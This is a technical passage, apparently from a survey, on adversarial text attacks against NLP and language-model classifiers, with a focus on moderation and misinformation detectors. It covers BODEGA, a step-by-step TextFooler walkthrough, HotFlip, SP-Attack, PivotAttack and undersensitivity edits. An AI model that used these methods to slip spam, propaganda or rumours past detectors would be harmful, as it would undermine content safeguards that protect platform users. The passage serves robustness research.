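### Why every two-class error belongs to one family

With two classes, we can also sort every error. Suppose the model classified the original text correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y, and the correct label for the altered text is still either y or t. There are then four possible outcomes.

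| Correct label of x' | Prediction for x' | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| y | y | No error |
| y | t | Oversensitivity |
| t | y | Undersensitivity |
| t | t | No error |

Every possible error in the table belongs to one of the two families. No error belongs to both, because the correct label cannot both stay the same and change.

This proof fails when there is a third label. Suppose the premise is "All the guests left before midnight" and the hypothesis is "Some guests left before midnight", which the premise entails. Changing "Some" to "No" makes the correct label contradiction. If the model switches from entailment to neutral, both the prediction and the correct label have changed, but they still disagree.

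With K labels and a correct starting prediction, K(K − 1) combinations of correct label and prediction are errors. Of these, K − 1 are cases of oversensitivity, K − 1 are cases of undersensitivity, and the remaining (K − 1)(K − 2) are neither. That leaves none for two labels, two for three labels and six for four. (These are counts of possible outcomes and say nothing about how often each one occurs.)

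The model's starting prediction must be correct. If a two-class model misclassifies the original text, an edit that changes its prediction but not the text's true label makes the model right.

### The direction of the attack still matters

With two classes, each text has only one wrong label, but a classifier can still make two kinds of error. A moderation system can pass a harmful post or block a harmless one, and most attackers want only the first. *From Insight to Exploit* therefore reports attacks only on spam, hateful or offensive posts, toxic comments and fake news, with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as the classifiers.

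Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, measured how much this restriction matters. They built BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation detectors, from four two-class tasks:

| Task | Text | What counts as non-credible | Share non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | It comes from a hyperpartisan source | 50% |
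| Propaganda | One sentence | It uses a propaganda technique | 29% |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 51% |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread | It starts from a rumour | 33% |

The fact-checking data originally had a third label for claims with too little evidence, which Przybyła and colleagues removed to make the task binary. With three labels, a model could misclassify a refuted claim as either supported or lacking evidence, so an attacker could choose which wrong label to target.

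They ran eight attack methods on about 400 texts per task. The attackers could see the model's numerical score and submit unlimited versions of a text. One attack tried 26 versions of a sentence about "the hysteria of the left" before replacing its first word, "Despite", with "Given". The classifier had labeled the original sentence propaganda with 94.76 percent confidence. After the change, it gave the opposite label with 54.65 percent confidence.

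The BODEGA score for such an edit is the product of three numbers. The first is 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it did not. The second estimates how similar the two texts are in meaning, and the third how similar they are character by character. The attack's score is the average over all attacked texts, so an attack scores well if it often changes the prediction with edits that are hard to notice.

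A two-class task has only one wrong label, so BODEGA's "targeted" and "untargeted" scenarios differ in which texts they include. The targeted scenario uses only non-credible texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The untargeted scenario uses the whole attack set, including credible texts and texts that the model originally misclassified, and it also counts an edit as a success when it corrects a wrong prediction.

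The table below gives the best score any attack achieved, first untargeted and then targeted. The four victim models were BiLSTM (a small network trained from scratch), BERT, and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.62 |
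| BERT | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.41 | 0.20 → 0.39 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.44 |

Targeting made fact-checking harder to attack for every model, and hyperpartisan news harder for every model except Gemma 2B. (Przybyła and colleagues name BERT as the exception, but their figures show otherwise.) Rumour detection became much easier to attack. Propaganda detection also became easier, except with BERT, whose score stayed the same.

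Class balance may explain part of this pattern. Non-credible texts are a minority in the propaganda and rumour data, so the models may have learned to predict "credible" by default, and would do so when an edit hides the evidence of a rumour. Four tasks are too few to confirm this. The effect is clearly large in rumour detection, where an attack that alters individual characters changed BiLSTM's prediction on 24 percent of all threads, but on 91 percent of the rumours it had caught. A platform that looked only at the first figure would badly underestimate how easily people could disguise a rumour.

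### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Przybyła and colleagues also found that newer language models were often more vulnerable than BERT. The largest gap, 27 percent, came from targeted attacks on fact-checking, where the best score was 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. Under targeted attacks, both Gemma models were more vulnerable than BERT on every task except hyperpartisan news.

The untargeted results are less clear. Gemma 7B was more robust than BERT on hyperpartisan news and propaganda, less robust on fact-checking, and about equal on rumours. The targeted scenario also tests each model on slightly different texts, because it includes only the non-credible texts that the model detected. BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, had the highest targeted score on all four tasks, so vulnerability does not simply grow with size. Today's leading models are far more capable than any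 of these four, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) follows up on these experiments but limits the attacker to 50 attempts per text, since social media platforms would probably block someone who submitted thousands of versions of a post. Its method, TREPAT, has a language model rephrase part of a text and then tries out the changes in small pieces, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in". TREPAT had the best BODEGA score in 15 of 16 combinations of task and victim classifier.

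The limit on attempts made a large difference for long texts. With unlimited attempts, an older method called BERT-ATTACK had changed BERT's prediction on 96 percent of hyperpartisan news articles. With 50 attempts, it changed none, while the more successful version of TREPAT changed 30 percent. In the TREPAT experiments, the Gemma models were again not necessarily more robust than BERT, but these were the same two sizes of Gemma, so the result is little evidence about later models.

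*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research up to June 2026 and found comparatively little work on attacks on language models, although the amount had risen recently. Some of the attacks it describes do not change the claim itself. For instance, an attacker can plant false documents where a fact-checking system will retrieve them.

### When a changed prediction is correct

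BODEGA scores edits on the assumption that a text closely resembling the original keeps the same correct label. To check this, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring edits from each task in BERT-ATTACK's untargeted runs against BiLSTM. They sorted the 80 edits by how each changed the text.

| Type of edit | News | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
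| Same meaning | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| Typing or punctuation change | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| Grammatical change | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Small change of meaning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Change confined to minor sentences | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Large change of meaning | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 |

They counted the 14 large changes of meaning as failed attacks and the other 66 edits, or 82.5 percent, as successes. Some of the successful edits were very slight, such as replacing "homes" with "houses" in a propaganda example or a comma with a question mark in a fact-checking example. News articles repeat their message so often that a change to one sentence rarely affects the whole, while changing a word or two can alter the meaning of a Twitter thread. These were the best-scoring edits against the weakest model, so the share of valid attacks among all the recorded successes could well be lower.

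In one of the failures, the evidence described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a film from 1986, and the attack changed the year in the claim from 1986 to 1987. The evidence supported the original claim but refuted the new one. BiLSTM changed its prediction, and because there were only two labels, the new prediction was correct. The automatic score still recorded a successful attack.

This can happen on a large scale. Fazla and colleagues extended an attack called BeamAttack and report success rates above 99 percent on BODEGA's tasks, although their detailed results include rates as low as 80 percent for rumours. Human judges examined a sample of the fact-checking edits and found that only 7 percent preserved the original meaning, while 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. Almost all of these edits came from attacks on a model trained further to resist attacks, so they may have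 needed more drastic changes than usual. A change of meaning does not always reverse a fact-checking label, but wherever it did, the model's new answer was correct.

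## How does an oversensitivity attack find its small edit?

Nearly all oversensitivity attacks find their edit by searching, and four choices define the search (the TextAttack library assembles its attacks from the same four parts):

- the goal, which may be untargeted or targeted
- the transformations, or the kinds of edit the attacker may make, such as swapping a word for a synonym
- the constraints, which throw out some of the edited texts, for example those whose meaning has drifted too far
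- the search method, which decides what edits to try and in what order

The constraints are a proxy for the correct label staying the same. The search method matters because the number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of words changed. If every word in a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements, there are 1,000 ways to change one word, but more than 10³⁴ possible versions of the review if any number of words can change.

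### Why image methods do not carry over

People who attack image classifiers can skip most of this search because pixel values are close to continuous. An attacker who knows the gradient can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the result is still a valid image. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *SEP-Attack* that two standard methods of this kind, FGSM and PGD, are hard to apply to text because text is discrete and different models split it into different tokens (words or fragments of words).

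An attacker could instead shift the list of numbers that represents each token, but the shifted list normally matches no word in the vocabulary. Moving to the nearest real word either restores the original or makes a much larger change than the gradient step. Some researchers have added noise to the lists without converting the result back to words, which can be useful in training. As *HotFlip* points out, this produces no actual text, so a spammer could not send the result as a message.

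### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that later work most often uses for comparison. TextFooler is black-box and relies on the model's probabilities.

The attack starts by measuring how much each word matters to the model. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the model gives the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the model still predicts Y after the deletion, the importance of w is

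I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the score also includes the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives only the first formula when describing TextFooler. With two labels, the ranking is the same, because any deletion that changes the prediction lowers F_Y more than any deletion that doesn't. With three or more labels, the extra term can raise a word's rank.

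The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the words by importance and drop stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
2. For the most important remaining word, collect up to 50 replacements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.) The embeddings come from a set built for finding synonyms, because ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.
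3. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining replacement into the sentence, compare the whole sentence with the original using a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discard any that fall below a set similarity.
5. Submit the surviving versions to the model. If any of them changes the prediction, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and return to step 2 with the next word.

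The published pseudocode differs from the written description in step 4 by comparing each new version with the text as edited so far. If the attack follows the pseudocode, several small changes in meaning could add up without any one of them failing the check.

### A worked example

Take the review "The plot is dull and the ending drags." All the probabilities in this example are invented. The model labels the review negative with a probability of 0.91, and TextFooler then deletes each word in turn. These are the results for the words that are not stop words:

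| Deleted word | Probability of negative | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| drags | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| ending | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Deleting "dull" changes the prediction to positive, so the word's score is the 0.49 drop in the negative probability plus the equal rise in the positive probability.

Suppose the nearest words to "dull" are "dullness", "blunt", "boring", "dreary" and "lacklustre". The part-of-speech check removes "dullness", and the sentence check removes "blunt", which has the wrong sense here. The probability of negative is 0.93 with "boring", 0.84 with "dreary" and 0.66 with "lacklustre". None of these changes the prediction, so the attack keeps "lacklustre", which gives the lowest probability, and moves on to "drags".

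Three replacements for "drags" pass the filters. "Lags" brings the probability down to 0.57, "dawdles" to 0.46 and "lingers" to 0.38. The last two change the prediction. If the encoder rates "dawdles" as closer to the original, the attack chooses it, even though "lingers" lowers the probability further. The final text is then "The plot is lacklustre and the ending dawdles." A reader still finds two complaints in it, but the model now classifies it as positive.

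This took 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and six for the substitutions. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. It would miss a pair of replacements that work only together if the first looks unpromising on its own.

### What TextFooler did to the models of 2019

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 texts from each test set. The strongest model they attacked was BERT, which was new at the time and which they had trained separately for each task.

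| Test set | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
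| SNLI (inference) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (inference, matched half) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

They report that accuracy fell below 10 percent for almost all models in all tasks, with less than 20 percent of the words changed. This slightly overstates the results. Counting the older networks they also attacked, accuracy fell below 10 percent in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test set. BERT's accuracy fell that far on only one of the five classification sets, and on AG the attack had to change 22 percent of the words. Still, nobody had shown such a large drop in BERT's accuracy before.

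Much of the attack's strength comes from ranking words by importance. When the researchers replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3 percent instead of 11.5 on MR, and 59.2 percent instead of 4.0 on SNLI. Removing the sentence-similarity check made the attack only slightly stronger and the replacements noticeably worse. In a comment about animated faces, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check and with "diction" when it didn't.

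Fake news was the hardest dataset to attack for all three models tested on it. The attack could easily make a model label a genuine article as fake, but making it label a fake article as genuine was much harder. Someone spreading false stories would want fake articles labeled genuine, so the fall in accuracy to 19.3 percent overstates what that person could achieve.

The filters also don't account for the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a review. But in natural language inference, if the premise mentions only a kid, the same swap turns an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, so the model should change its answer.

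### Using the gradient to choose a swap

TextFooler queries the model once for each word it deletes and each replacement it tries. HotFlip instead uses white-box access to estimate the effect of all possible swaps at once.

The method represents each character in the text as a list with one place for every symbol in the alphabet. The list holds a 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 everywhere else. Changing the letter a to b moves the 1 from one place to another. If J is the loss on the correct label, the estimated effect of the change is

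change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the places for the two letters at that position. For example, if the derivative is 0.3 for the current letter and 1.9 for another (invented figures), the swap should raise the loss by about 1.6.

One run of the model and one gradient calculation give these derivatives for every position and symbol. A 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible swaps, each of which would otherwise need its own query.

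This is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the loss keeps the slope it has at the original text. It is reliable for tiny changes, but replacing a letter is a large change, and the slope may be quite different afterward. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each edit. It also uses a beam search, which keeps several promising edited texts at each step (ten in the experiments), while a greedy search keeps only one.

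The same calculation works on whole words, but the gradient doesn't measure whether a swap preserves meaning. The swap that raises the loss most in "this was a good movie" may well be "good" to "bad". The researchers therefore required the original and replacement words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and ruled out stop words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules, edits of one or two words succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those the classifier had labelled correctly. TextFooler has much higher success rates, but it uses a looser similarity threshold and doesn't limit the number of words changed, so the two results do not conflict.

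### Replacements that fit the context

A synonym list doesn't account for the surrounding sentence. TextFooler once replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another, because the two words are close in another sense of "shows". To avoid such mismatches, BERT-ATTACK, one of the methods in the BODEGA tests, takes its replacements from a masked language model. Such a model, such as BERT, has learned to guess hidden words from the words around them.

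The guesses usually suit the grammar and the topic, but they may not preserve the meaning. If "cold" is hidden in "The food was cold", "delicious" fits just as well. So attacks of this type still need a similarity check.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, object that these methods propose the same replacements whatever model they are attacking. Their own attack trains the proposing model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. The reward for an edit is

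r = α × (drop in the victim's confidence) + (1 − α) × (sentence similarity),

where α sets the balance between fooling the victim and keeping the meaning. The confidence is the probability that the victim gives the correct label. After training, the attack ranks tokens by the effect of deleting them, much as TextFooler does, and tries the learned replacements greedily. On SNLI and MultiNLI it reduced BERT's accuracy to about 2 percent within 20 queries per text, where TextFooler had needed between 60 and 86. The count of 20 leaves out the queries spent on training, though, and the attacker trained against the same BERT classifiers that it later attacked. The saving therefore helps only someone who can practise cheaply on the victim, or on a good copy of it, beforehand.

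### Changing single characters

Character edits rely on readers still understanding a word that contains a typo. In one of HotFlip's examples, a news story described Soweto's 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from World, with 57 percent confidence, to Sci/Tech, with 95 percent.

HotFlip attacked a classifier that builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. It could change up to 10 percent of the characters in a text, but it could not turn one real word into another, since that might alter the meaning. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the texts, even when success required the classifier to give the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters. The edits had little effect on crowdworkers who labelled the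 stories, whose median accuracy was 87.5 percent on clean texts and 85.7 percent on altered ones.

The network's internal representations help explain the result, because the edits in effect turned one word into another. After "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words to the new representation were "moral", "coral" and "morals", and "local" was no longer among the closest five. After "talk" was changed to "taln", the neighbours included "tall" and "tale". A model with a fixed word list fails differently, because it replaces any string not on the list with a single marker for unknown words and so loses the original word.

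Models that work with fragments of words can also fail. In an example from *RL-ATTACK*, BERT correctly predicted, with 92 percent confidence, that a premise entailed a hypothesis ending in the word "people". Replacing the final full stop with the letter "g" produced "peopleg" and changed BERT's prediction to neutral, with 58 percent confidence.

The methods so far differ in what the attacker must know and in how they try to keep the correct label unchanged.

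| Method | Access to the model | Assumption about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Probabilities | Near-synonyms of the same part of speech keep the label if the sentence embedding stays close |
| HotFlip on words | Gradients | A stricter similarity limit for each word is enough |
| BERT-ATTACK and similar methods | Usually probabilities | A word that suits the context keeps the label if it also passes a similarity check |
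| HotFlip on characters | Gradients | Readers recover the original word from a misspelling |

### One word is often enough

*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that many successful attacks change only one word. On the MR film reviews, single-word changes made up 49 percent of TextFooler's successful attacks and 66 percent of CLARE's, which uses a masked language model. The same words also recurred in successful attacks. For example, adding "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business stories as technology.

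To measure this weakness, they take the texts that a classifier labels correctly and try every word in its vocabulary in every position. The flip capability of a word w, written κ(w), is the share of texts whose prediction changes when w replaces at least one of the existing words. The robustness of the classifier, written ρ, is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position works. It follows that

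ρ = 1 − (the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary).

For a BERT classifier, the exact value of ρ was 90.9 percent on AG news and 83.8 percent on MR. Because the vocabulary has about 30,000 words, even a ρ of 90.9 percent means that an average news story has about 2,700 words that would each change its prediction if put in the right place. The most powerful 0.1 percent of words could each change the prediction on at least 38.7 percent of the news stories and 49.4 percent of the film reviews.

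But ρ counts every changed prediction, including the correct ones. Switching from positive to negative when "awful" replaces "good" lowers a classifier's ρ, so even a perfect classifier would score below 100 percent. As a measure of oversensitivity, ρ is only useful for comparing classifiers that respond about equally well to real changes of meaning.

The attack, SP-Attack, filters for meaning. It puts each of the 50 words with the highest κ in every position, which gives 2,150 candidates for a 43-word news story. It tests these in random order until 50 have changed the prediction or none are left. It then selects the one that best balances sentence similarity and fluency from those that changed the prediction. The researchers count this edit as a success only if its sentence similarity exceeds 0.8.

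| Attack on BERT | Success on AG | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 72.4% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| SP-Attack (one word only) | 82.7% | 93.5% |

TextFooler's original results on the same two datasets correspond to success rates of about 87 percent. The similarity requirement probably explains much of the difference, although each group also trained its own copies of BERT.

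Computing κ exactly took 197 hours on a GPU for AG and 115 for MR, so Xu and colleagues normally estimate it with a gradient approximation like HotFlip's. This requires white-box access, but only once. An insider could calculate the list of 50 words and leak it, and anyone with the list could then attack the classifier through ordinary queries.

### Rewording without a guided search

Attacks that look for the worst possible edit reveal little about how a model handles ordinary rewording. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) tested ordinary rewording on natural language inference models. They used the language model Flan-T5-XL to rephrase each hypothesis while keeping its meaning. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face".

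The researchers accepted a paraphrase only if the inference model under test judged that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other, meaning that the model treated them as equivalent. If the model then gives the two sentences different labels against the same premise, its answers contradict one another, and at least one must be wrong. Establishing this requires no outside judge, but the researchers also had two people check 100 pairs, who judged 99 percent of them equivalent.

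The researchers tested six models trained on MultiNLI. For each hypothesis that a model labelled correctly, they tried five paraphrases and recorded whether any of them changed the label. The label changed for 12.9 percent of the hypotheses on MultiNLI, and for an average of 23.7 percent on two datasets the models had not trained on, SNLI and the deliberately difficult ANLI.

The second figure combines 16.5 percent on SNLI with 41 to 49 percent on the three parts of ANLI. The models had originally answered only 27 to 53 percent of the ANLI questions correctly, and guessing among three labels would get about 33 percent. Many of the correct ANLI answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to disturb.

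Arakelyan and colleagues also conclude that about half of the changes went to the opposite label. But they count every change away from neutral as a reversal, because neutral has no opposite. Among entailed hypotheses in MultiNLI, 13.4 percent changed label but only 2.8 percent switched to contradiction.

These rates are far below TextFooler's, as expected, because the paraphrases weren't designed to cause mistakes. They are also harder to dismiss, since users reword things all the time. Larger models offered limited protection. Larger versions of the DeBERTa model did slightly better on MultiNLI, but not consistently on the other datasets. DistilBART, a compressed model, had a rate of 16.8 percent on MultiNLI, compared with 12.4 percent for the full-sized BART.

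### Attacks on language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks aim to use less information and fewer queries. Liu and colleagues go furthest and send the victim model no trial queries. They develop their edits on a group of substitute models and submit only the finished texts, hoping that texts that fool the group will also fool the victim. Their attack first changes more words than its distortion limit allows, then undoes the changes that contribute least until the text is within the limit.

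Such transfers often fail. Jin and colleagues gave two older networks the altered IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled BERT, and those networks still labelled 84 to 85 percent correctly. SEP-Attack transfers better than earlier methods in tests that include commercial services from Google and Alibaba.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sees only the model's labels and may send at most 100 queries per text. It looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that, if left in place, nearly always keeps the label the same, whatever happens to the other words. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" was not enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. The attack then swaps pivot words for near-synonyms.

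Each query returns only a label, so the method has to estimate how strongly a group of words determines the prediction by randomly changing the other words and counting how often the label stays the same. A bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among several options, chooses which groups get more queries.

The table gives the success rates. "Prompted" means that the language model received instructions but no training on the task.

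| Victim | Yelp | Yahoo | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the task | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 29.6% |

Training Qwen on the task made a large difference, lowering the attack's success rate on all five datasets. The trained Qwen also resisted the attack better than BERT on every dataset except Yahoo. A model that is only prompted may separate the categories less clearly, which would leave more texts close to a decision boundary. Yahoo's questions fall into ten topics, so an untargeted attack can succeed by reaching any of nine wrong labels.

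Liang and colleagues compared eight attacks. The choice of attack affected success much less than the choice of victim model and dataset. Against the prompted Qwen, all eight succeeded on 83 to 94 percent of the Yahoo texts but only 12 to 16 percent of the Yelp reviews. PivotAttack was usually the best, often by a percentage point or two.

Limited access to the model clearly lowers an attack's success rate. On MR, TextFooler's results amount to a success rate of 87 percent against BERT, using the model's probabilities and an average of 166 queries. PivotAttack succeeded 47.5 percent of the time using only labels and at most 100 queries. But it also changed far fewer words, 5.9 percent compared with 16.7, so access doesn't explain the whole difference.

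The words that matter most to the model are often the ones that matter most to the reader, so an attack that targets them can change the sentence's meaning. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack selected "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues praise this choice because, they say, changing these words destroys the positive sentiment. If it does, the correct label has changed too, and the edit is not a valid oversensitivity attack.

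Attacks also still choose poor synonyms. *LBA* (2026), another attack that uses only the model's output labels, fooled LLaMA-7b-chat by replacing "notch" with "buttocks" and "prompt" with "expeditious". Most readers would notice these changes at once, though the paper presents them as an example of superior similarity and fluency.

Most of these victim models are small or old. The Qwen model has 1.5 billion parameters. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) tested larger commercial systems, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with additional tests on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, but all four are now well behind the leading models. The rates against Gemma and Qwen are good evidence that prompting a language model does not by itself make a robust classifier, though they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

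An attack can have a low success rate because its search was short, as with Welbl and colleagues' word swaps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a search model before and after it was trained to resist simple manipulations. The training seemed to help a great deal when the attack could try roughly 8,000 edited versions of a text, but much less when it could try about 131,000. The 3.9 percent success rate against the trained Qwen on Yelp comes from an attack limited to 100 queries.

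## How does an undersensitivity attack change the meaning but not the prediction?

TextFooler and HotFlip search for an edit that changes the model's prediction without changing the correct label. An undersensitivity attack can instead search for an edit that changes the correct label but not the prediction, and the result can still be a natural sentence. The attacker adds, removes or replaces a word or two on which the correct label depends, commonly in one of five ways.

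| Edit | Example | When the correct label may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "You need to install Ubuntu" becomes "You need to uninstall Ubuntu" | The word has little bearing on the label |
| Added negation | "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?" | The negation falls on a side remark |
| Removed negation | "The plot is not dull" becomes "The plot is dull" | The rest of the text outweighs the change |
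| Swapped name | "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?" | The label does not depend on names, as is usual for sentiment |
| Swapped word of the same part of speech | "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" | The new word happens to be a synonym |

Replacements are easier to find for an undersensitivity attack than for an attack that must preserve meaning. Welbl and colleagues point out that meaning-preserving attacks depend on synonym lists or collections of paraphrases, which are incomplete and contain mistakes. An undersensitivity attack can use names and words that software extracts from any large body of text, because two random names rarely refer to the same thing.

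### What the search looks for

Suppose a classifier gives the review "I would recommend this hotel to anyone" a probability of 0.92 for positive. An attacker tries three edits (the probabilities are invented):

| Edited review | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| I would never recommend this hotel to anyone | 0.35 |
| I would hardly recommend this hotel to anyone | 0.58 |
| I would recommend this hotel to no one | 0.93 |

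All three edits make the review negative. The first changes the classifier's prediction, so the attack fails. The second succeeds if the prediction only has to stay the same. The third also passes the stricter test that Welbl and colleagues use, which requires the original prediction to have a higher probability than before the edit, so a search would choose it. TextFooler starts with the words that most affect the model's prediction, whereas this attacker looks for words that matter to the reader but barely affect the prediction.

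Antonyms are good candidates because models often represent opposites similarly, the problem that TextFooler's special embeddings are meant to avoid. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured how close pairs of words are in the internal representations of several language models. In the Pythia models, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in closeness at the first layer, but the difference then disappeared. A probe, a small classifier trained on the same representations, could still identify antonyms, almost perfectly for Llama. This shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to predict a label.

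### Negation and antonyms in dialogue models

Niu and Bansal tested models that write replies, so there was no label to keep or change. Their main data came from technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. One edit negated the first verb in each utterance, and another replaced the first verb, adjective or adverb that had an antonym with that antonym.

They scored each reply by its overlap with the reply a person had written. One F1 score measured overlap in technical verbs such as "install" (activities), and the other measured overlap in technical nouns such as "root" (entities). The human reply answered the original conversation, so a model that took account of a negation should have given a less similar reply and scored lower. The next table gives the results for a model called VHRED. Its last two columns show how similar the edited conversation and the new reply are to the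 originals, measured by average word embeddings.

| Edit to the conversation | Activity F1 | Entity F1 | Similarity of conversation | Similarity of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | | |
| Negation added | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Antonym | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Words paraphrased | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Sentences paraphrased | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Negation and antonyms made no statistically significant difference to the F1 scores, while both kinds of paraphrase lowered them. A second model, trained partly by reinforcement learning, showed the same pattern. Niu and Bansal conclude that the models did not respond to changes in meaning.

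The F1 scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the model seldom matched the human reply to begin with, so its scores had little room to fall. The replies also changed after a negation. Their similarity to the original replies was 0.69, about the same as after a harmless swap of neighbouring words (0.71). Comparing verb negation with paraphrasing gives better evidence. Both left the conversation equally similar to the original by the embedding measure, but the paraphrase changed the reply more, even though it should have made no difference.

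The right reply to a negated support request is also unclear. Niu and Bansal acknowledge that some edited conversations may not correspond to any real task, but argue that a sound model should at least respond differently.

Niu and Bansal's second task gives a clearer result. Two programs each held a private list of entries and had to find the one entry they shared, either by chatting or by proposing an entry. Negation, antonyms and the other edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models had no effect on DynoNet, the system tested on this task, so Niu and Bansal tried cruder changes.

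| Messages between the programs | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 16.1 |
| Every word random | 82% | 22.9 |
| Every word random except named entities | 95% | 17.2 |
| Normal, but with misleading entities | 77% | 24.1 |

The programs did as well as before when every word except the entities was replaced at random. They were evidently using little besides the entities, which explains why adding "not" made no difference. With fully random messages, they still completed the task 82 percent of the time, which shows that they could often succeed just by proposing entries until one matched. Completing the task is therefore poor evidence that a system has understood the conversation.

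### Searching for a question the model ignores

Welbl and colleagues built a true search. They attacked BERT on SQuAD2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which the paragraph does not answer. The attack works as follows:

1. Software tags the names and parts of speech in the training paragraphs. This yields an average of 5,126 names of each type, such as people or places, and 2,337 words for each part of speech.
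2. The attacker takes a question that the model answers, and skips those it marks as unanswerable, since an altered version would probably be unanswerable too.
3. The attacker replaces one name, or one word, with randomly chosen alternatives of the same type and runs the model on each version. The number of alternatives, η, limits the search at each step.
4. If any version passes the higher-probability test, the search stops and counts a success.
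5. Otherwise the attacker keeps the five versions with the highest probability for the old answer and makes a further swap in each, with a fresh random draw. This is a beam search with a width of five, and it continues for at most ρ rounds.

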